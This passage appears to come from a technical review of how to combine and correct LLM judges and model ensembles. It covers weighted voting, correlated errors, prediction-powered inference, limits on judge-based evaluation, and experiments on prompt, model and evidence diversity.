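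Ignoring the links between judges can reverse the result, as an extreme example shows. Judges 1 and 3 usually agree, judge 2 usually disagrees with both, and yes and no are equally likely before the votes. Judge 1 votes no, and the other two vote yes. A rule that uses every judge's exact error rates but treats the judges as independent gives yes a probability of 97%. The correct probability is 4%, because this pattern of votes occurs 0.48% of the time when the answer is no and 0.02% of the time when it is yes.

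Agreement among judges can be informative even when no single vote is. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe judges who each vote yes half the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Nearly all of them tend to vote the same way when the answer is yes, but their votes are split when it is no. With enough judges, one can infer the answer from how closely they agree, but the votes provide no information to a rule that assumes they are independent.

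The experiment used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and fitted the models to their votes without using the true answers. A plain majority vote was right on 80% of items about whether a passage answers a question, 69% of items about toxicity and 60% of items about whether a summary is correct. Weighting the votes as if the judges were independent raised these figures to 82%, 72% and 61%. The Ising model in which the links between judges depend on the true answer reached 90%, 79% and 68%.

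These are large gains, but the method needs many items. The fuller model has 43 numbers to estimate for six judges and would have 421 for 20. The proofs assume that these numbers are known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether fitting them to votes preserves the advantage. The fitting procedure looks for two groups of items with different voting patterns, but these could be, say, long and short summaries rather than right and wrong ones.

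### Weights based on agreement

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, start from the weights that would be best if the designer knew how accurate each model was. On questions with K options, a model that is right with probability x should get a weight of

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

A model that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. With four options, a model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 3.3 and one with 60% accuracy gets 1.5, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. The formula is optimal if the models err independently given the true answer.

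Without known answers, Ai and colleagues estimate the accuracies from second-order information, which describes how one model's answers vary with another's. The idea is easiest to see with two options. Independent models i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement a satisfies

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1)

With three models, the pairwise agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the equations give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But if models 1 and 2 are copies with 70% accuracy and model 3 is independent with 80% accuracy, the equations give 100%, 100% and 62%. Dawid and Skene's method produced the same false accuracies for the copies and D.

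Ai and colleagues also propose a simpler rule called inverse surprising popularity. With two options, it weights model j's vote by 1 plus the average of 2aᵢⱼ − 1 over the other models, which gives more weight to models that often agree with the rest. The ordinary "surprisingly popular" rule, applied to the same data, uses 1 minus that average and so favours dissenters. Ai and colleagues prove that, for independent models at least as good as guessing, the inverse rule gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does, and the ordinary rule gives it a smaller one. Dissenters deserve more weight only when the majority is often misled. They argue that misled majorities are less of a problem for language models than for people, but this is hard to reconcile with the strongly correlated errors that other researchers have measured.

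The experiments tested the rules on GPT-4o and three smaller models, which chose the preferred chatbot answer (UltraFeedback), answered exam questions (MMLU) and predicted which women would drop out of a telephone health programme (ARMMAN). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Items | Majority | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
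| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

Voting with the estimated weights scored 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than a majority vote, but on MMLU the best single model still beat every voting rule. Gains were larger with weaker models, reaching 14 points for one combination.

Much of the improvement may come from breaking ties, which are common among four voters. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 17% to 25%. At most two models can be right on such a question, so a majority vote can be right only if a two-two tie is broken correctly. On MMLU, the choice of models mattered more than the voting rule. With the best rule, all eight models that Ai and colleagues tried scored 88.6% together, less than a plain majority vote among the four strong ones.

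Little room for improvement remains if the voters share most of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

### A test in which no rule helped consistently

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five rules on yes-or-no questions, with open-weight models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five models and combined them in these ways:

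- a majority vote
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the models expected each answer to be
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, based on the models' predictions of how other models would vote.

No rule consistently beat a single sample. On factual questions, a majority vote raised gpt-oss-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left Gemma-3-4B at 61%. On questions about events after the models' training, no rule did better than chance. Pooling votes from all five models, 125 per question, did not produce a rule that worked across the benchmarks either.

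Three of the four benchmarks had 100 questions each, so most accuracies were uncertain by 8 to 10 points either way. These tests could not have detected a gain of one or two points, such as Ai and colleagues report.

Some of the apparent harm from voting is also doubtful. On common-sense questions, gpt-oss-20B was right in 62.5% of single samples but only 38.9% of majority votes, and two other models showed similar drops. Voting can lower accuracy this much only if the samples split almost evenly on many questions. Yet when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, the winning answer on this benchmark changed in only 1.5% of cases. The gap between 62.5% and 38.9% may therefore reflect differences in how the researchers collected or counted the answers.

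The answer that the "surprisingly popular" rule rejected was correct 80% of the time on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. The exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models could answer, and single samples from the five models were right on only 10% to 28% of these 35. Reversing almost any summary of the models' answers would therefore have worked well, and the rule's accuracy for each model was close to that of a majority vote. The result is thus weak evidence of a flaw specific to the rule.

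Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little sign of the informed minority that the rule depends on. The models predicted one another's votes much better than they identified the truth, and their stated confidence followed expected agreement nearly as closely as it followed accuracy. The researchers suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions that need a search or a human check, not to choose answers.

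They also tested whether models agree when there is no correct answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick B would not explain this. The models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Shared factual knowledge therefore can't be the only reason that models agree, though the test does not measure how much these similar responses contribute to errors on real questions.

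### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

A majority vote treats wrongly approving a bad item and wrongly rejecting a good one as equally serious. Li and Hai instead choose how many approvals to require. They measure the loss from a rule as

loss = share of good items rejected + κ × share of bad items approved

where κ reflects how common bad items are and how much more it costs to approve one than to reject a good one. Suppose five independent judges each approve 80% of good items and 25% of bad ones, and κ is 4. Requiring three approvals rejects 5.8% of good items and approves 10.4% of bad ones, for a loss of 0.47. Requiring four rejects 26.3% of good items but approves only 1.6% of bad ones, which lowers the loss to 0.33.

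Li and Hai tested this on the votes they had collected from 28 models, with committees of three to nine voters and values of κ from 0.25 to 4. Unlike the other rules in this section, their method uses known answers. They used the answers to half the items to estimate each voter's approval rates and the correlations between voters, then measured the loss on the other half.

Its average loss was 15.7% lower than that of majority voting. About 82% of the reduction came from choosing a threshold based on the losses that errors would cause, while still treating the voters as independent. Modelling the voters' correlations changed the threshold in 41% of cases but supplied only the remaining 18% of the reduction. The first share is large partly because the baseline, majority voting, ignores how large those losses are. Without known answers, a designer could still require more approvals when bad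 approvals cause large losses, but would have to guess how many.

### Why the results differ

Weighted rules can help only if the voters differ. Repeated samples from one model all have the same expected accuracy, and Ai and colleagues prove that a plain majority vote is the best rule for such samples if they are independent given the answer. Most of the positive results come from panels of different models, and the gains were often largest when a panel mixed weak models with stronger ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mostly pooled samples from a single model, so a better rule could gain little.

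Yes-or-no questions are in one respect the least favourable case for voting, because all wrong votes go to the same answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable. When models write their own answers, wrong votes can be split among several answers. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 20% to 63% of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On the MATH benchmark, the range was 65% to 87%, so a correct minority would have had less chance of winning.

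All the rules that learn from agreement also need voters who are right more often than not, at least on yes-or-no questions. In the equation for the rate of agreement, replacing every accuracy x by 1 − x changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. Three independent models that are right 20% of the time therefore agree exactly as often as three that are right 80% of the time. Assuming that the models are usually right is reasonable for toxic comments or ordinary exam questions, but it would have been badly wrong for the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. No number of additional votes would have revealed the error, though checking ten answers usually would.

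## Experiments that correct judges with a checked sample

Checking ten answers can reveal that a judge is usually wrong, while a few hundred can show how far off its average score is. An analyst can then use that error to correct the judge's average over thousands of unchecked answers. Most research on this concerns judges that pass or fail each answer, and aims to estimate what share of a system's answers are good.

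### Correcting with two error rates

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and a system is correct 40% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 36 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 incorrect ones, so the system appears to be correct 54% of the time.

To work backwards, let s be the share of good answers that the judge passes, f the share of bad answers that it passes, and θ the true share of good answers. The pass rate is

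p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges.

This judge overstates the accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones. A system that is right 95% of the time would have a pass rate of 87%. The judge also shrinks differences between systems by a factor of s − f, which is 0.6 here, so two systems that are 10 points apart appear only 6 points apart.

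An analyst can estimate s and f by having people mark some of the answers that the judge has graded. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 unchecked answers and 200 checked ones, for 21 values of θ. At all but a few of these values, the 95% intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals, which allow for uncertainty in s and f, contained it about 95% of the time.

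### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use the two error rates. It subtracts the judge's average error in the checked sample:

estimate = pass rate on unchecked answers − (pass rate on checked answers − share of checked answers that are good)

Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen answers and find that 86 (43%) are good. The judge passes 112 (56%) of the same answers, so its average error is +13 points. Subtracting this error from its 54% pass rate on the unchecked answers gives an estimate of 41%. By chance, the sample has a higher share of good answers than the full set, but this also raises the judge's pass rate on the sample, so most of the excess cancels out.

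A tuned version, called PPI++, uses only part of the judge's information:

estimate = share of checked answers that are good + λ × (pass rate on unchecked answers − pass rate on checked answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how well a verdict predicts whether an answer is good. Here, 36 of every 54 answers the judge passes are good (67%), compared with 4 of every 46 it fails (9%). When verdicts are plentiful, the best λ is the difference between these two shares, 0.58.

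### How many answers to check

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. Applied to the worked case, its formulas give the approximate number of checked answers needed for a 95% interval of a given size, assuming the checked answers are a random sample and verdicts are practically unlimited.

| Method | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
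|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only, no judge | 90 | 370 | 1,020 |
| Correction by error rates | 170 | 690 | 1,920 |
| PPI | 80 | 310 | 860 |
| Tuned PPI | 60 | 240 | 670 |

A practitioner who wants to know this system's accuracy to within 5 points should therefore check about 240 answers and use tuned PPI. Estimating the difference in accuracy between two such systems to within 5 points takes about 480 checked answers from each if the samples are independent, because the variances of the two estimates add.

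Correcting by error rates needs more checked answers than ignoring the judge. It uses the checked sample only to estimate s and f, and ignores the share of good answers in that sample. It also divides the sampling error by s − f, which makes that error larger. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than this correction unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, with judges that were right on only 60% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, the error-rate intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

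Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a judge's verdicts by its error rates beats using the checked sample alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers, this condition is easiest to meet when the system being judged is right half the time, and even then the judge must be at least 85% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

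They also give an example in which 200 checked answers give an interval less than 0.1 wide. But the raw pass rate in that example is 30%, which is the rate expected from this judge when every answer is wrong. At a pass rate of 54%, 200 checked answers split evenly between good and bad would give an interval about 0.2 wide.

A weak judge may not save any checking. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with a tenth of the human votes as the checked sample. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with s − f between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for correction by error rates, 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for tuned PPI. Counting only the 41 to 49 checked votes would have given narrower intervals, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula.

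### Correcting a panel's verdict

A panel's majority verdict is also a pass or a fail, so an analyst can treat the panel as one judge and compare its verdicts with the checked answers. Neither correction requires the members to err independently, because the panel's measured error rates and average error already include any mistakes they share.

Suppose a panel has three members, each of which passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If they err independently, the majority passes 97% of good answers and 22% of bad ones. If they are copies that always vote alike, the majority passes 90% and 30%, the same as each member. Suppose the panel of copies passes 54% of all answers. An analyst who measured each copy separately and assumed independence would estimate that 43% of the answers are good. Using the panel's own measured error rates gives the correct figure, 40%.

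Correlation between panel members still increases the number of checked answers needed. With tuned PPI, an interval of ±5 points takes about 170 checked answers for the independent panel and 240 for the copies. The analyst also has to fix the voting rule before looking at the checked answers, because choosing whichever of many rules looks best on them would make that rule's errors seem smaller than they are.

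An analyst could instead estimate how often an answer is good for each combination of verdicts, but five judges can produce 32 combinations and nine can produce 512. With five judges, a hundred checked answers would average about three per combination. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) finds that simpler pooled scores often capture most of the useful information on current benchmarks. A full table of combinations becomes valuable when the judges' verdicts interact and there are enough checked answers to fill it.

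### Why a judge saves at most half the checking

Developers most want to reduce checking when they evaluate a new model, but the available judges may be no better than that model, meaning that their verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that in this case no unbiased correction can reduce the number of checked answers needed by more than half, however many verdicts are available.

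Take a model that is right on 90 of 100 questions and a judge whose verdicts are right 90% of the time:

1. The model gives 10 bad answers, and the judge makes 10 mistakes. A judge that passed everything would also make exactly 10 mistakes, so 90% accuracy alone does not show that its verdicts are informative.
2. At best, the judge fails all 10 bad answers. Its 10 mistakes must then be good answers that it fails.
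3. The judge has now passed 80 answers, all of them good, and failed 20, of which half are good. The verdict leaves no doubt about the 80 but says nothing about which of the 20 are good.
4. Before the verdicts, the variance per answer was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, it is 0.25 for a fifth of the answers and zero for the rest, or 0.05 on average.
5. The number of checked answers needed is proportional to this variance, so the judge reduces it by a factor of 0.09/0.05 = 1.8.

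If the judge instead fails 5 bad answers and 5 good ones, the factor is only 1.25. In general, the best factor is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues show that r² is at most one half when the judge is no better than the model, so the factor cannot exceed 2.

In their tests on exam questions (MMLU) and chatbot answers (MT-Bench), pass-or-fail verdicts gave a factor above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies to any judge, including a panel or a group of crowdworkers.

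The limit does not apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, the factor could be up to 4. The limit also assumes that the checked answers are chosen at random. Sampling separately by subject could help if the judge is stronger in some subjects, but when GPT-4 judged a stronger Claude model, the factor stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects.

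### When new cases differ from the checked ones

Checked samples are expensive, so developers reuse them. Whether an old sample can correct new verdicts depends on what has changed. The table shows each method's estimate, with unlimited data, for a system that is right 40% of the time.

| Situation | Raw pass rate | Error rates | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers resemble the checked ones | 54% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
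| 60% of the checked answers were good | 54% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| The judge passes 45% of the new bad answers, not 30% | 63% | 55% | 49% | 45% |

In the second row, the judge behaves as before, but the checked answers come from a better system. Correction by error rates still works because, unlike both versions of PPI, it doesn't use the share of good answers in the checked sample. Tuned PPI relies on that share more heavily than the other version does. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased as the share varied from 25% to 75%.

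In the third row, the judge's behavior changes, perhaps because the new system's bad answers are more persuasive. Correction by error rates now does worst, because dividing by s − f magnifies the change. A rise in the pass rate from 54% to 63% could mean a better system or a more lenient judge, and neither the old sample nor the new pass rate can show which.

Checking a fresh random sample of the new answers solves both problems. If that is too much work for every update, a small fresh sample can at least test whether the old error rates still hold.

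### Comparing two systems

The same problem arises when one checked sample is used to correct the scores of two systems. Suppose both systems are right 40% of the time and the judge passes 90% of each system's right answers, but it passes 30% of the first system's wrong answers and 45% of the second's. Their raw pass rates are 54% and 63%. Applying the first system's error rates to both changes these to 40% and 55%, so the correction widens a false gap from 9 points to 15.

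*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger failure on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, and the table shows Gemma's apparent lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates, one sample for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
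| Error rates, a sample for each | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, a sample for each | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's good answers from bad ones (s − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. Tuned PPI got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value. With such a weak judge, tuned PPI relies mainly on the checked questions, and an unlucky draw of those may explain the miss.

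Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each system and not sharing a correction if the values clearly differ. But similar values don't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two systems were practically tied, and the interval for the difference in s − f included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

Judges can rank systems in reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80% of two-option questions correctly and marks a system's answer correct only if it matches its own. System A answers all of those questions correctly plus another 5%, and system B answers all of them correctly plus another 10%. The judge marks the additional correct answers as wrong, so it gives A 95% and B, the better system, only 90%. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs when the systems correctly answer every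 question that the judge answers correctly. Real systems miss some of those questions, but when Llama 3 70B judged the ten leading models on MMLU, it still changed their order considerably, despite being 79% accurate itself.

### When the checked answers are wrong

All these methods treat the checkers' marks as the truth. If people and judges make the same mistake, the correction leaves it in place.

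Suppose the checkers recognise every good answer but also accept a tenth of the bad ones, because those answers contain a false claim that most people believe. They will mark 46% of the system's answers as good when only 40% are. The judge's 54% pass rate then appears 8 points too high instead of 14, so PPI corrects it to 46%. Checking more answers in the same way would narrow the interval around 46%.

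If the judge also accepts the false claim, it will appear more accurate than it is. It passes 18 of every 60 bad answers, but the checkers count 6 of those 18 as good. By the checkers' marks, the judge passes only 12 of 54 bad answers, or 22% instead of 30%. Correction by error rates also gives 46%.

Checkers' random mistakes are easier to handle than their shared ones, because several people can mark each answer independently and take a majority vote. Correcting shared mistakes requires a more reliable source, such as a specialist or a program that runs the code. An analyst can have specialists re-mark a random part of the checked sample, then use the same formulas to correct the checkers' average.

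The way a study defines quality can bias its results just as a mistake shared by the judges can. The studies on Chatbot Arena treat users' votes as the truth, so their corrected scores estimate which answers users prefer. If confident but false answers sway users, the corrected scores will favor those answers too.

### Using limits on the error rates

An analyst who cannot check the current system's answers may still know upper and lower limits on the judge's error rates from earlier work. Those limits give a range for the true share of good answers. If the judge passes between 85% and 95% of good answers and between 25% and 35% of bad ones, a pass rate of 54% means between 32% and 48% of the answers are good.

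Shen and colleagues combine such limits with a small checked sample. Their method searches for the true failure rate and the two error rates that best fit all the data, keeping the error rates within ranges set from the checked sample. These ranges are wide when the sample is small. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned PPI. Estimating error rates separately for different levels of judge confidence raised the reduction to about 30% when few answers had been checked.

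Fixing an error rate at an assumed value reduces random error, but this benefit shrinks as the sample grows, while the bias from a wrong value remains. So the method helps most with small samples. When failures are rare, an accurate false-alarm rate matters most. At a true failure rate of 5%, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the assumed detection rate.

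### From an average to a single verdict

An analyst who knows that 40% of a system's answers are good still doesn't know which ones. PPI subtracts 14 points from an average, but subtracting 14 points from a single pass would be meaningless. An analyst can at most convert a single verdict to a probability, much as a recalibration curve converts a forecast. In the worked case, a passed answer has a 67% chance of being good, so someone who used every passed answer would get a bad one a third of the time.

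These probabilities depend on the system as well as the judge. If the same judge grades a system that gives good answers 90% of the time, 96% of the answers it passes are good, but so are 56% of the answers it fails. The verdict on a single answer can therefore be misleading even when we know the judge's error rates exactly and the corrected average is right.

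## Experiments that make the pool more diverse

Correcting shared errors requires checked answers, which are expensive, so many developers try to prevent the errors by pooling agents that differ. They raise the sampling temperature, vary the prompts, combine models from several developers or give each agent different evidence. These changes make the answers more varied, but the pooled answer becomes more accurate only if the spread of the answers grows by more than the agents' individual errors do.

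Fortuna and Bertalanič tried most of these changes on one task. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected 2.51 million answers. The results may not hold for leading models, because the models tested were small and answered without extended reasoning. They had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 11 of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion.

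### Thirty copies of one model

The models were bad at the task. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of questions, and off by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%.

About 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors was common to all its answers on a question, so averaging could remove little of the error. Using thirty agents instead of one cut the error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. If each model's errors had been just as large but equally likely to fall above or below the truth on every question, thirty agents would have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

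A set of Science Olympiad questions gave a similar result, with a median error reduction of 1.0%. The one large gain came from 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, where thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b cut the error by 21.7%. Random error made up more of the total on these questions, about 24% for the median model, but 15 questions are too few to draw firm conclusions.

### Temperature and prompts

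Fortuna and Bertalanič tested four models and found that raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of their answers, but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most. The higher temperature mainly added random error, which averaging removed.

Prompts can do more, because a different method may lead to a different mistake. When each of five agents got its own template for breaking a problem into steps, the team's error fell by 4.6% and the variance of the item-level error fell by 10%. But this was one of six prompt changes in the experiment, and its benefit is not statistically significant after correcting for the six tests.

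*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer effect on error correlation. The study compared eight runs of one prompt with one run of each of eight different prompts, using five models and 12 benchmarks. In mathematics, for example, one prompt asked for algebra and another for estimation. The varied prompts lowered the correlation between runs in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. But the accuracy of the majority vote changed little, and it sometimes fell.

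The effective number of reports helps explain this. For one 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the correlation between runs was about 0.59, so even unlimited runs were equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Lowering that correlation by 16% would raise the limit to 2.0. Some of the measured fall in correlation may not be a real improvement, since extra random mistakes also lower it.

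Varied prompts can even introduce a shared error. The smallest model was guessing on a benchmark with two answer options, and the varied prompts led it to pick the second option 77% of the time. The correlation between its runs rose by 90%.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an attempt to vary the prompts in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems on limited hardware. The system took a vote among eight attempts at each problem by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Nitarach replaced some of the usual prompts with others that told the model to try small cases first, work backwards or classify the problem.

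| Prompts used for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Usual prompt for all eight | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Five usual, three others | 40 |
| Three usual, five others | 40 |
| Two each of four prompts | 38 |

The experiment shows no sign that variety helped, but it does not establish Nitarach's conclusion that more variety made performance worse. Each mix ran only once, and runs with the usual prompt alone ranged from 34 to 42. The three mixes also average 39.3, the same as the baseline.

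Nitarach explains this by saying that the attempts were already uncorrelated, because the estimated correlation was negative on every problem where it could be calculated. That result is an artefact of the formula. If v of N attempts at a problem are right, the calculation takes the share of pairs in which both are right, v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)), subtracts (v/N)² and divides by the variance. The result is −1/(N − 1) whatever the model answered. This gives −0.14 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, the values Nitarach reports. The method cannot measure correlation across many problems, which is the correlation that limits voting.

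The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with its smaller relative gpt-oss-20b lowered the score by 8 problems. Choosing better among the attempts might also have helped. The competition's hosts estimated that the larger model solved about 45 of the 50 problems in at least one of 20 attempts.

A prompt can also change the direction of a shared error. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. Adding a definition and examples to the prompt shifted one model's average error and could reverse its sign. Averaging over prompts with opposite biases would cancel part of the error, but a developer would need known answers to identify those prompts.

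### Mixing models

Errors from different models were less alike than errors from the same model. Fortuna and Bertalanič formed teams of five from all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five of their 15 models. The typical mixture had an error 6.3% lower than the average for its members' single-model teams. For the five models of most similar accuracy, the reduction was 6.6%, about four times what a single model gained from answering five times instead of once.

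But a developer who knew which model was best would usually have done at least as well without mixing. The mixture of the five similar models was no more accurate than a team using only the best of them, and no mixture beat gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model overall. Mixing did not reduce the overall bias either, because every model's average error was positive.

Amin and colleagues found much the same with larger models. Mixing model families reduced the error slightly but consistently, though the mixture was often still worse than the strongest single model. Mixing models of different sizes from one family, or raising the temperature, helped even less.

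One might hope to find better mixtures by measuring how diverse the members are and picking the most diverse group. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, shows how this can go wrong. One candidate measure is the share of items that two models do not both get right. It obeys an exact identity:

diversity = 2 × (1 − average accuracy) − share of items both get wrong

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of items and are both wrong on 5%. Their diversity is 15%. Two other models are each right on 60% and are both wrong on 30%, which gives a diversity of 50%. The second pair scores higher even though its errors are more strongly correlated (0.58, compared with 0.44). Across the three benchmarks in the audit, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so choosing the group with the highest diversity would mostly have meant choosing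 the weakest models.

Kim then took every possible group of three models and compared its majority vote with its best member.

| Benchmark | Models | Groups in which the vote beat the best member | With the best member chosen on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 30 | 9.95% | 16% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 22 | 4.68% | 13% |
| Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 20 | 0.61% | 3% |

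The last column is the fairer test, because a developer has to choose the best model before seeing how it does on new items. These rates still understate what a careful designer could achieve, because many groups combined one strong model with two much weaker ones. In every group, another member was right on at least one item that the best member got wrong. But the two weaker members overturned a correct answer from the best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

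After Kim adjusted for the members' accuracy, groups whose members were wrong together less often tended to gain more from voting. Part of that is inevitable, because two wrong votes out of three make the majority wrong. In an exploratory test on new items, none of the diversity measures much improved predictions based on the three members' accuracies alone.

### Better candidates or more varied ones

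The same problem arises when a language model reads several candidate answers and writes a final one. A mixed panel may beat a single agent because its answers vary, or because some of its members are better. In a second audit, *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) separated these explanations by varying the candidates given to the final model. That model answered 200 questions from the FRAMES benchmark with no candidates, one candidate, three copies of one candidate, and three separately generated candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

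| Source of candidates | None | One | Three copies of one | Three different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 46.5 | 45.2 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Stronger panel | 46.5 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 62.0 |

The stronger panel, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5.5, raised accuracy by 15.5 points. A single candidate from that panel added 8.8 points, so more than half of the gain came from better answers and did not require variety. The other two candidates added the remaining 6.7.

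In the original panel, the final model did 2.7 points better with three different candidates than with three copies of one, but 3.7 points worse than with a single candidate and 5 points worse than with none. The three copies were a poor baseline because repeating a weak answer seems to have made the final model more likely to accept it. An experiment that compared only varied and repeated candidates would have shown a gain from variety and missed that the panel made results worse overall.

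### Different evidence and tools

Agents that read different documents should make less similar mistakes than agents that read the same ones. Kim tested this by generating candidate answers from different evidence. The final model scored 16 points lower on the FRAMES benchmark and 13 points lower on MultiHopRAG when it was given only these answers than when it answered directly from evidence.

The FRAMES and MultiHopRAG benchmarks both contain questions that require facts from several sources. An agent that sees only some of those facts may be unable to answer, and its short answer leaves out the facts it did find. Giving the final model the original evidence along with the candidate answers raised its accuracy on FRAMES from 47.2% to 65.7%, about the same as with the evidence alone (65.6%). On MultiHopRAG, accuracy was 91.0% with the evidence alone and fell to 80.7% when the candidate answers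 were added. Agents that search separately should therefore pass on the evidence they find, not just their answers.

A new tool helps only if it addresses the cause of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in a Fermi estimate and let a program multiply them. This raised the error of teams of three by half an order of magnitude. The models' errors had come mainly from choosing the wrong factors, not from arithmetic, and the product of several wrong factors could be further off than a single guess.

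### Programs written independently

Software engineers have studied shared errors for decades. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This protects against a mistake in one program if the others do not fail on the same input.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial on one million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric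 calculations.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They generated 69 programs from the original specification, using 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

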